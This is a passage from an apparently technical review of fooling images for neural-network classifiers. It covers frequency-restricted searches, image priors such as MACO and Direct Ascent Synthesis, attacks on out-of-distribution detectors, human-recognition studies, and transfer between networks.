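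The best evidence for the second reading comes from experiments that alter the training data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest change within each frequency band that altered a network's answer. For MNIST and ImageNet, small low-frequency changes were enough, while high-frequency changes had to be large. These differences disappeared when random directions replaced DCT waves. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The sensitive band moved to the high frequencies with the information, though the new profile was not an exact mirror image of the old one. The band would not have moved if the architecture or the training algorithm alone had fixed the preference for low frequencies.

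In a further experiment, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only a 16 × 16 block of coefficients. A network trained on these images became almost invariant to high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, because it depended on the fine detail that had been removed.

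The frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on how it is trained as well as on the dataset. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks most sensitive to low frequencies on all the datasets they tested. They could also move a network's sensitive band by adding a penalty to the training loss, and adversarial changes moved with it. Sensitivity therefore seems to follow the frequencies that a particular network has learned to use, with the dataset as a major influence.

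The effect of architecture is less clear. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They created adversarial examples without a frequency limit, then removed the high frequencies and gradually restored them. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40% because the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the attack returned. For transformers, the low and middle frequencies of the attack caused much of the loss in accuracy. Even with heavy filtering, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial images than on equally filtered natural ones.

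Krishnamachari and colleagues, by contrast, found an ImageNet transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that an ImageNet transformer relies strongly on middle frequencies, and less on high ones than a CIFAR-10 network does. The datasets and methods differ, so these results do not establish that transformers in general rely more on particular frequencies. Filtering a finished attack shows only which frequencies made that attack effective, and an attack confined to another band might work just as well.

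Some of the disagreement also comes from labels such as "low", which are harder to compare than cutoffs in cycles per picture width. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet maps cover frequencies only up to 31 cycles per picture width, so "all but the lowest" includes much that others would call low. Maiya and colleagues number their frequencies by the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 block, as the JPEG format does. If they also applied the transform block by block, the slowest-varying pattern would correspond to about 14 cycles across a 224-pixel picture, close to the limit of the n = 32 mask, and most of their "low" band would lie above that limit.

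Recent multimodal models, which process both images and text, also do not fit the high-frequency interpretation. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added noise of equal strength in different frequency bands and found that each model lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies it was most sensitive to. Like nearly all the work above, both studies altered existing images.

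### Starting without a photograph

A direct test has to synthesise the whole picture. *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) comes closest to such a test, with what it calls low-frequency fooling images. Wujunde optimised pictures for confidence on VGG19, a convolutional ImageNet network, using several methods that discourage fine noise, and then tested whether other networks assigned them to the same class. The default target was "starfish".

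Unrestricted gradient ascent produced pictures that four other networks assigned to the target class only 1% to 2% of the time. Randomly rotating, scaling and shifting the picture during the search raised this to 67% to 79%, and optimising Fourier coefficients raised it to 72% to 83%. Using gradients to adjust a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) worked best, at 91% to 96%.

Wujunde attributes the improvement to low frequencies, but his experiment can't isolate their effect. None of the methods sets a hard frequency limit, and he doesn't compare them with an equally small random set. Random rotation and shifting also favour patterns that survive being moved, and other networks may rely on such patterns for reasons unrelated to frequency. He counts the CPPN pictures he evolved without gradients among his low-frequency images, but they transferred in at most 1% of cases, so smoothness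 is evidently not enough for transfer. He also reports only how often the other networks chose the target class, not their confidence.

Other evidence shows that a classifier can be highly confident in an image without fine noise. The regular CPPN patterns of Nguyen and colleagues fooled AlexNet, though they may contain sharp edges, which a strict frequency limit would exclude. Kumano and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network confidently classified a solid green square as a plane. A uniform colour has only one nonzero frequency coefficient per channel, the constant term, so it satisfies every low-frequency mask down to n = 1. This example shows that high confidence is possible under even the strictest mask for one class of one network, but not how many classes a search could reach in this way.

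None of these experiments combines a blank start, a hard mask and a random control set of frequencies of equal size. Synthesising a picture at several resolutions at once is no substitute for a hard mask, because it favours low frequencies without excluding high ones. Given the photograph experiments, a masked search would likely succeed on ordinary ImageNet networks, probably with less contrast than its random control. This prediction is untested, and a network's sensitivity may be different around a photograph than around a grey square.

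### What a confident low-frequency image rules out

If a masked search reaches 99.99% confidence, and the confidence survives the removal of any leftover high frequencies, then that network does not need fine texture to assign that class near-total confidence. Such a result would also show that a meaningless image can receive high confidence without containing pixel-scale noise. Wujunde suggests that this noise comes from the way gradients travel back through convolutional layers. That may explain why unrestricted searches produce the noise, but it could not explain high confidence in an image without it.

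Two results suggest that a classifier can be highly confident about a low-frequency picture and still need finer detail to recognise real objects. Kumano and colleagues' network was nearly certain about a plain green square. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a network of the same design, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.9% of normal test images correctly, but only 18.6% after a filter removed everything above 5 cycles per picture width. The two networks were trained separately, so this is not a direct comparison within one network.

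The connection is more plausible on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes classified 84.6% of photographs correctly, and 54.2% after a filter removed all frequencies above 20 cycles, so the low frequencies gave this network substantial evidence about the class. But the broad patterns that a search finds may still have little in common with those in photographs of that class, and the mask does not make them similar.

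If a network classifies a low-frequency image with high confidence, that does not show that it ignores high frequencies, because the search sets them to zero and never tries other values. Testing for that invariance requires adding many different high-frequency patterns to the optimised image and checking whether the confidence stays high. The network that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained on filtered CIFAR-10 images would probably pass this test, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network might fail it even if its confidence on the optimised image was close to 100%.

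A failed search is harder to interpret because the network may need fine texture for that class, or the search may have had too few variables, too little contrast or too few steps. If a search over an equally small set of random frequencies also fails, the number of variables is a likely cause. If it succeeds with the same contrast and number of steps, the missing high frequencies are the better explanation.

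## Priors that make the result recognisable

A hard frequency limit removes noise from an optimised picture, but it also removes the edges and fine texture that real photographs contain. Other priors leave every frequency available and make natural-looking pictures easier for the search to reach. The results are often recognisable, but it is unclear whether their recognisable features come from the network or the prior.

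### Penalties, shifts and noise

Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(x) = Σ [(x(i, j + 1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i + 1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

Here x(i, j) is the brightness in row i and column j. A search for high confidence subtracts a multiple of this sum from its objective, so static lowers the objective. The exponent β sets how strongly the penalty favours gradual changes over sharp edges. Suppose the brightness along a row rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a sudden jump adds 1 to the sum, and so does a ramp of ten equal steps. With β = 2, the jump still adds 1 but the ramp adds only 0.1. Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes with β = 1. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but washed out the picture. Blurring the picture after each step of the search similarly weakens real edges along with the noise.

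Another approach is to disturb the picture at random before computing each gradient, so that over many steps the search maximises the average score of the disturbed copies. Stripes one pixel wide swap light and dark whenever the picture moves sideways by one pixel. In a linear classifier, if all shifts of up to 16 pixels either way are equally likely, averaging over the 33 positions leaves only 1/33 of the stripes' gradient, while a wave with one cycle across a 224-pixel picture keeps about 96% of its gradient.

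Convolutional networks respond to many textures wherever they appear, so shifts mainly suppress patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to such patterns. Pooling and strided convolutions (which skip positions) leave a chessboard pattern in the gradient.

In a deep network, adding random noise to the picture during optimisation favours pictures that still score highly after small changes over those whose scores fall sharply. The noise would not change the average gradient of a linear classifier, because that gradient is the same for every input.

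### Rescaling the frequencies

*Feature Visualization* also changes the variables it optimises. The picture is x = F⁻¹(w · z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, z holds the new variables and w holds fixed weights that are larger for low frequencies. The weights make the entries of z similar in size for a typical photograph. They scale each step twice, once in the gradient for z and once in turning z back into a picture. With w = 1/f, plain gradient ascent therefore changes a coefficient at 1 cycle per picture width 10,000 times as much as one at 100 cycles that has the same gradient.

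This rescaling is called preconditioning. It does not move the local optima, but it can change which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it leads to a different optimum in practice or only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same optimum. But the rescaling seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other priors switched off.

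The method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy in the results than in ImageNet photographs. They had not seen this with LeNet or VGG. Their alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency and optimises only the phase, which determines where the waves' peaks fall:

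x = F⁻¹(m · exp(iφ))

The magnitudes m are averages over natural images, and φ is the set of phases to optimise. People recognise objects mainly from phase, because edges appear where waves line up. Fixing the magnitudes keeps every frequency present and stops any from growing, so high-frequency noise cannot accumulate. Unlike preconditioning, it also excludes most pictures, since few have exactly these magnitudes.

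Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures per method from each network and tested them on six other ImageNet classifiers. For pictures made with a ResNet, these classifiers assigned the intended class 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the rescaled Fourier method. The methods also used different random alterations, so phase-only optimisation may not account for the whole difference.

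The more natural pictures had lower scores. Removing MACO's random crops and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7, but made the pictures less like real photographs.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class unit more. Participants who had seen MACO pictures for that unit did better than those who had seen rescaled Fourier pictures, and the Fourier group did not do detectably better than people shown no pictures. MACO uses the same magnitudes for every class, so the useful information must have come from the network. But Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some features a network relies on may only show up in pictures with an unnatural spectrum, so MACO could hide them.

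### Pretrained generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched only among pictures that a pretrained generator could draw. They had a generator G that turned a list of numbers y into an image, and they maximised

Φₖ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where Φₖ is the logit for class k. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the generator to y, while both networks' weights stay fixed. Training had taught the generator to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and to make the results hard for another network to tell from real photographs. The search also kept each entry of y within the range typical of real images.

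The pictures looked far more realistic than earlier ones, with whole objects in plausible surroundings. But the generator had learned from photographs, so it, rather than the classifier, could have supplied the realistic colours, textures and layouts.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures without a generator. They mainly used CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that each output a vector of 512 numbers. CLIP is trained on images and captions so that the vectors of an image and its caption are similar. The search maximises the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and that of a phrase such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", rather than a softmax confidence.

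The picture is a sum of components at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ)), for r = 1, 2, …, 224

Each Pᵣ is a colour image of r × r pixels, which the resize function enlarges to full size. P₁ is a single colour, P₂ has four pixels, and P₂₂₄ has full detail. The tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Together the components contain about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the picture they produce.

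The search works as follows:

1. Build the picture on a canvas of 336 × 336 pixels, which leaves a margin for shifting.
2. Take 32 crops of 224 × 224 pixels, each shifted from the centre by a random amount of up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Compare every crop with the phrase using three CLIP models, and average the gradients.
4. Update all the components at once by plain gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.2.
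5. Repeat for 100 steps, then keep the central 224 × 224 pixels.

The whole run takes seconds on one graphics processor. Fort and Whitaker also steer the result with extra phrases. For example, giving "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight keeps the requested words from appearing as text in the picture.

In their ablation, optimising the pixels directly produced noise. Adding the random alterations and using several models gave the picture some structure, and adding the multi-resolution sum made it coherent. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which introduced the sum, showed a similar sequence for a phrase about the University of Cambridge. Optimising at full resolution alone produced noise. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, adding shifts brought out the shapes of buildings, and adding the full set of resolutions made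 the scene clear. Both ablations were judged by eye and added the multi-resolution sum last, so they do not show what it would do on its own.

### Why the sum changes the result

P₂₂₄ can represent any image on its own, so adding the coarser components doesn't restrict which images are possible, but it does change how much each pattern changes in one step. Each number in Pᵣ controls a block of roughly (224/r)² pixels, and its gradient adds up the gradients of those pixels. For a broad pattern, the pixel gradients in a block mostly have the same sign, so the coarse components change a lot and the finer ones add to the change. For single-pixel noise, the pixel gradients cancel in every large block, so almost all the change comes from P₂₂₄.

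We can estimate the size of this effect by treating enlargement as copying each number into a block. A component can then represent a pattern of f cycles per picture width only if r is at least about 2f, and it moves that pattern (224/r)² times as far per step as ordinary gradient ascent would. Summed over all components, this factor is about 14,000 for a pattern of 2 cycles, about 1,050 for 20 cycles, and 1 for the finest stripes. Since no factor is zero, the search has the same stationary points as ordinary gradient ascent. But in 100 steps, the finest patterns barely change unless their gradient is thousands of times stronger than that of the broad patterns, so the final picture is likely to consist mostly of broad patterns.

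Fort and Whitaker report that the power in their pictures falls as 1/f², as in natural photographs, and take this as a sign that the prior leads to natural-looking solutions. The factor calculated above falls roughly as 1/f, except near the finest frequencies, and power is proportional to the square of a wave's size. If the gradients, added up over the run, contain all frequencies about equally, the power in the sum will fall roughly as 1/f², whichever network supplied them.

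Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the values in Pᵣ fall off approximately as 1/r, which fits this explanation. If the gradients of different pixels are unrelated, the sum of (224/r)² of them has a typical size proportional to 224/r. The natural spectrum is therefore probably due mostly to how the picture is built, and is weak evidence about what CLIP has learned.

### Do discriminative models contain generative knowledge?

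Fort and Whitaker conclude that discriminative models contain rich generative knowledge, and suggest that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". The results support part of this, because the sum, the shifts and the noise are the same for every phrase and contain no information about volcanoes or Cambridge. The information that makes one picture look like a volcano and another like old college buildings must therefore come from CLIP.

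A generative model also has to distinguish likely pictures from unlikely ones, but CLIP's score doesn't reliably favour natural pictures over noise. Fort and Whitaker note that ordinary inversion often produces noise that matches the target vector almost perfectly, so the prior has to steer the result towards natural pictures. They also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason, which makes it hard to support a claim about all discriminative models.

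Ordinary classifiers can also yield recognisable pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised the sum against seven ImageNet classifiers at once, and the chatbots GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly identified all eight pictures they were shown. Using several classifiers also acts as a prior, because a pattern that only one of them responds to raises their combined confidence only slightly.

Being recognisable is a much lower standard than looking like a photograph. In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) evaluated generated images with FID, which compares their feature statistics with those of real images and is lower when the two are more alike. On captions from the MS-COCO photograph collection, Direct Ascent Synthesis scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three. GLIDE, a model trained to generate images, scored 12.2.

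The method in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), which optimises pixels directly with random alterations and penalties, scored 140.1, so the multi-resolution sum had no advantage on this measure when used with a single model. D'Orazio and colleagues' method reached 72.5, but it starts from a blurred real image and steers the result towards the CLIP vectors of other real images, so more of the picture's content may come from outside the network being inverted.

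### The same prior with a different network

Keeping the prior fixed and changing the network separates their contributions to the image. Optimising the input to a network with random weights shows what the prior and the architecture can produce without learning. Repeating this with a network of the same design trained on different data shows which features of the image depend on training.

Fort and Whitaker did not try Direct Ascent Synthesis on an untrained network. Such a network would almost certainly not produce a volcano from a text prompt, because its text and image vectors would be unrelated. The test would still show whether the smooth shading and the 1/f² spectrum appear without training, as the calculation above suggests they might.

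The control matters more when the target comes from a picture. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed images from their CLIP vectors and treated the amount of preserved detail as evidence for the method. But He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, had found that reconstruction does not require training. They ran a metamer search on VGG, matching its activations for a reference picture, and got better reconstructions with random weights than with trained ones. Reconstructions from the last pooling layer showed barely recognisable contours when the network was trained, but were still a good likeness when it was untrained.

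He and colleagues chose the random weights for their main experiments layer by layer, keeping the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. However, purely random weights also gave lower reconstruction error than the trained network. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) found the same with a trained decoder, and suggests that training discards details that classification does not need. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the activations kept information about the picture, not that the network learned anything about images. These results don't settle whether the same is true of CLIP's 512 numbers, since even the untrained VGG gave only rough contours from its first two fully connected layers.

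Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a prior, using their pretrained generator. They trained three CaffeNet networks on 2,000 classes each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered versions. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail for the altered classes, while its pictures for the ordinary classes were often coherent and realistic. The network therefore influenced layout, colour and sharpness, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs.

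In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found why some classes gave poor pictures. The search rarely produced a whole school bus, and only 2% of the training photographs in that class clearly showed one. When the researchers moved that 2% into a separate class and trained a new network, the search produced whole buses for the new class.

Comparisons between CLIP models show that training also affects the pictures. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* found that models trained on 12 million or 15 million image–caption pairs gave worse pictures than a model of the same design trained on 400 million. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), the same search produced mainly noise with ordinary CLIP and recognisable subjects after adversarial training. An ordinary CLIP model can thus contain the information needed for a recognisable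 picture even when a search with a weak prior returns noise.

However, the quality of the pictures is a poor measure of how much a network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues got worse pictures from their generator for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 than for CaffeNet, an older and less capable classifier. They suggest that the generator works better for networks similar to the one it learned from, or that gradients pass less easily through deeper networks.

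## Checking that a found input is far from the data and not a quirk of one network

High confidence alone does not show that a picture is far from the training data, that people cannot recognise it, or that other networks respond to it similarly. There are tests for all three, but each can give misleading results.

### Distance from the training images

The most direct measure is the pixel distance to the nearest training image, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. It reliably detects when the search has reproduced a training image, because the distance is then close to zero. It is much worse at showing that a picture is unlike a photograph. If the pixel values of photographs vary around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25, and unrelated photographs vary independently, then two unrelated photographs with 150,528 values each are about 137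 apart. Random static is only slightly further from a photograph, at about 148, and a plain grey square is closer than another photograph, at about 97.

Smooth, low-contrast pictures also tend to have small pixel distances to training images, so pixel distance is least informative for the results of low-frequency searches. Pixel distance also needs a baseline, such as the distances from new photographs to their nearest training images.

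Distances between a network's activations depend less on small shifts and more on content than pixel distances do, but the activations should come from a network other than the one being probed. Raising a class's logit tends to move the probed network's final activations towards those of real photographs of the class, so a short distance there may show only that the search worked.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, ran into this problem with DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels or captions. Starting from a white canvas, they used a SPOOF-like search to bring the picture's features closer to the average features of 50 photographs of an ImageNet class. After 50,000 tries per class, the pictures were still white apart from about 900 altered values, or 0.6%. Their median cosine similarity to the class average was 0.637, compared with 0.610 for real photographs of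 the class, though their mean was lower, at 0.537 compared with 0.580. Measured by DINOv3's own features, white pictures with coloured specks were about as typical of the class as real photographs.

The result was very different when Gupta and colleagues classified the same pictures using the features of a second network, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The intended class ranked first among 1,000 for only 0.2% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

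They also searched against OpenCLIP, where the pictures matched captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" better than real photographs did, with an average similarity of 0.331 against 0.267. Real photographs are easy to beat on this measure, because CLIP's image and caption vectors lie in separate regions, and even a photograph and a fitting caption score only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimised a single unrecognisable image against the titles of ten famous artworks at once. It scored about 0.54 with every title, while the artworks themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33.

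Gupta and colleagues also blended their pictures gradually into real photographs of the same class. The similarity to the target often fell sharply partway and recovered only near the photograph. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of picture match the target in different ways. But fading the specks probably ruins most of these pictures, as mild JPEG compression or a small crop did, and that may explain part of the drop.

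A second network is also an imperfect measure of distance, because it cannot detect differences that it ignores and may share the first network's weaknesses. A network trained on different data with a different objective is safer. Comparing how the probed network's inner layers respond to the picture and to photographs can help explain the mechanism behind its classification, but does not measure how far the picture is from the data.

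### Detectors, and inputs that defeat them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and accepts it as familiar if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is useless for checking the result of a confidence search because the search maximised that probability.

Other detectors use the final activations h. The Mahalanobis distance to class k is

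MDₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

where μₖ is the class's average activation vector and Σ describes how activations spread around their class averages. Dividing by the spread makes a deviation count for more in directions where real images hardly vary. This is not completely circular even in the probed network. Changes to h within the last layer's null space leave every logit the same, so a confident picture can be highly unusual there. But the distance is also a smooth function of the pixels, so a search can lower it in the same way as it raises a logit.

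In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested detectors that had to tell CIFAR-100 images (familiar) from CIFAR-10 images (unfamiliar). He altered 128 of the unfamiliar images to make the detectors accept them as familiar, changing no pixel value by more than 1/255.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
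| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

The relative version subtracts the distance to one distribution fitted to all the training images. Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. A search against both at once brought the plain Mahalanobis distance down to about 69%, compared with about 55% for either network alone.

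In another test, Fort changed the original 32 × 32 images before enlarging them to 384 × 384, and the AUROC fell only to 93.11%. Enlarging a small image produces mostly low frequencies, so restricting changes to low frequencies may make this detector harder to defeat. However, the test used only 32 images, and the smaller size also cut the number of search variables from 442,368 to 3,072.

Small changes to an image can still fool newer detectors. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 and found that three common scores fell below 4% AUROC on CIFAR-10. Their own method takes the median score over 25 noisy copies of the input and favours scores that vary little between copies. Its best version reached 59% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100, a large improvement but still close to guessing.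 Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, had already shown that small changes can make familiar images look unfamiliar, as well as the reverse. All these experiments altered existing images. A search from a blank canvas doesn't have to stay close to an original, so fooling a detector that way should be no harder.

Some detectors fail even on images that weren't optimised to fool them. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes two generative models and an autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it) that accept blurry or single-colour images as familiar. A low-frequency probe may well be blurry, so acceptance by one of these detectors is very weak evidence that the probe is close to the data.

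How well a detector works also depends on how the underlying network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture and data but different training methods. Many detectors worked well with the standard training recipe and worse with others, and a network's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well detectors would work on it. Anyone using a detector to check a probe should therefore first test the detector on ordinary unfamiliar images with the same network. If the detector passes that test and played no part in the search, its rejection of the probe is good evidence that the probe is far from the data, but its acceptance is much weaker evidence that the probe is close to the data.

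### What people see in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues noted that people who already know the label of a CPPN image can often see why the network chose it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can also work out the label without being told it. They showed people 48 of the CPPN images, explained that a machine had labelled them, and asked which label it had given. In the first experiment, 185 people chose between AlexNet's label and one picked at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and it was the majority choice for 45 of the 48 images.

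Separate groups then did harder versions of the task. One group chose between AlexNet's top two choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden ring. Another chose from all 48 labels. In the first experiment, 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, compared with 91% when choosing between the top two and 88% with 48 labels. A further group saw the same 48 labels but answered the question "What is this?" instead of guessing what a machine would say, and 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

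Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure doesn't measure how much participants agreed with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. Average agreement with 48 labels was 10%, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half the images. Agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as the one for "chainlink fence", depicted their class.

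Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered four labels for each, varying the alternatives to the network's label. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", one group chose from "volcano" and three random labels. Another group chose from "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain an orange curve.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance | Study |
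|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or one random label | 74% | 50% | Zhou and Firestone |
| Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | Zhou and Firestone |
| 48 labels | 10% | 2% | Zhou and Firestone |
| Network's label or three random labels | 50% | 25% | Dujmović and colleagues |
| Network's label or three similar-looking things | 28.5% | 25% | Dujmović and colleagues |

When the alternative labels are random, people may need only a visible connection between the picture and the class, such as a shared colour, to pick the right one. Alternatives that look similar test whether people can see what distinguishes the class. That is closer to the network's task, since the network gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence with "lighter" and "missile" among its 1,000 options. But this test can easily be made too hard. Dujmović and colleagues chose alternatives that resembled the image, and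 people might also do badly on a blurred photograph if the alternatives were chosen that way, so the test needs blurred photographs as a baseline.

Whether an image counts as a fooling image depends on whether people recognise it unaided, and neither format tests this. A test would have to ask people to name the picture without giving them a list of labels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier's softmax output cannot represent this difference.

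The choice of images matters at least as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues evolved several images per class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people to pick the ones that fit best and worst for ten classes. In a new test, people's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best-fitting images and below chance for the worst. In a test with ten labels, agreement was about 26% for ImageNet fooling images and near the chance level of 10% for MNIST ones.

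Results for static images are mixed. Zhou and Firestone asked people which of eight evolved static images matched a label and five example photographs, and people chose correctly 29% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. On close inspection, many of these images have a small object-like shape near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with more than 99% confidence. People choosing between three of these images performed at chance, and they didn't match any individual image significantly better than chance. So a network can classify an image with near certainty when people recognise nothing in it, but each probe has to be tested on people to show that this is true of it.

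### Transfer to other networks

*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports how often images evolved to fool one network also fool another. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images for each network, and tested them on the other. They used 1,000 images per ImageNet network and 300 per MNIST network.

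| Result on the two copies | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Both give the same label with at least 99% confidence | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Original is more confident, among images with the same label | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Most ImageNet images therefore kept their label on a retrained copy, but few had near-certain confidence on both networks. The 6.1% partly reflects the images' confidence on the original network. The median there was 88% in the main experiment, so probably fewer than half the images could have met the 99% condition. The average loss of confidence from one copy to the other would be a better measure. The last row shows that confidence nearly always fell, as expected if the search fits each image partly to the details of one network.

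Transfer was weaker between different architectures. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Guessing would give the intended label 0.1% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to maximise the average confidence of three networks, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which is possible only if every network gave at least 70%. The median over all classes was 65.2%. An average near 65% can occur even when one network gives the class no confidence, because two networks near 100% and a third at zero average about 67%. Testing whether the images transfer would require leaving at least one network out of the search, which here used all three.

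Tests on newer models range from almost no transfer to a great deal. The SPOOF searches of Gupta and colleagues ran separately against each network, so they do not show that one image can fool several. Their later white-canvas pictures hardly transferred at all:

| Network used in the search | Network tested | Intended class ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Same network | 93.9% |
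| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 0.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Same network | 85.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2% |

The two OpenCLIP models are closely related, with one dividing the picture into 16-pixel patches and the other into 32-pixel patches, but pictures optimised for one still rarely worked on the other.

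*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) is the clearest counterexample, though it altered photographs instead of starting from a blank image. Its changes, made with CLIP, also misled several commercial image search services and two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. GPT-4 described an altered photograph of a pizza as three chickens behind a wire fence, and Claude-3.5 described altered bread as a hen in what appeared to be a wire cage. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the changes work. But both chatbots mentioned wire in their descriptions without having a list of classes to choose from, so the changes probably contained some structure that many networks respond to.

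How well images transfer therefore depends heavily on the search. Wujunde's pictures also transferred anywhere from almost never to more than 90% of the time, depending on the method. His evolved CPPN pictures transferred far less often than those of Nguyen and colleagues, although he mostly targeted a single class. If the search never favoured patterns that two networks might share, a failure to transfer is weak evidence about whether they have learned similar things.

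### What transfer implies

When two networks give a probe the same label, they may have learned the same feature from the data, their architectures may make them respond similarly, or both. Testing the probe on retrained copies of a network can show that the result is not an accident of one training run, but it can't show which explanation is right, because the copies share everything except their starting weights.

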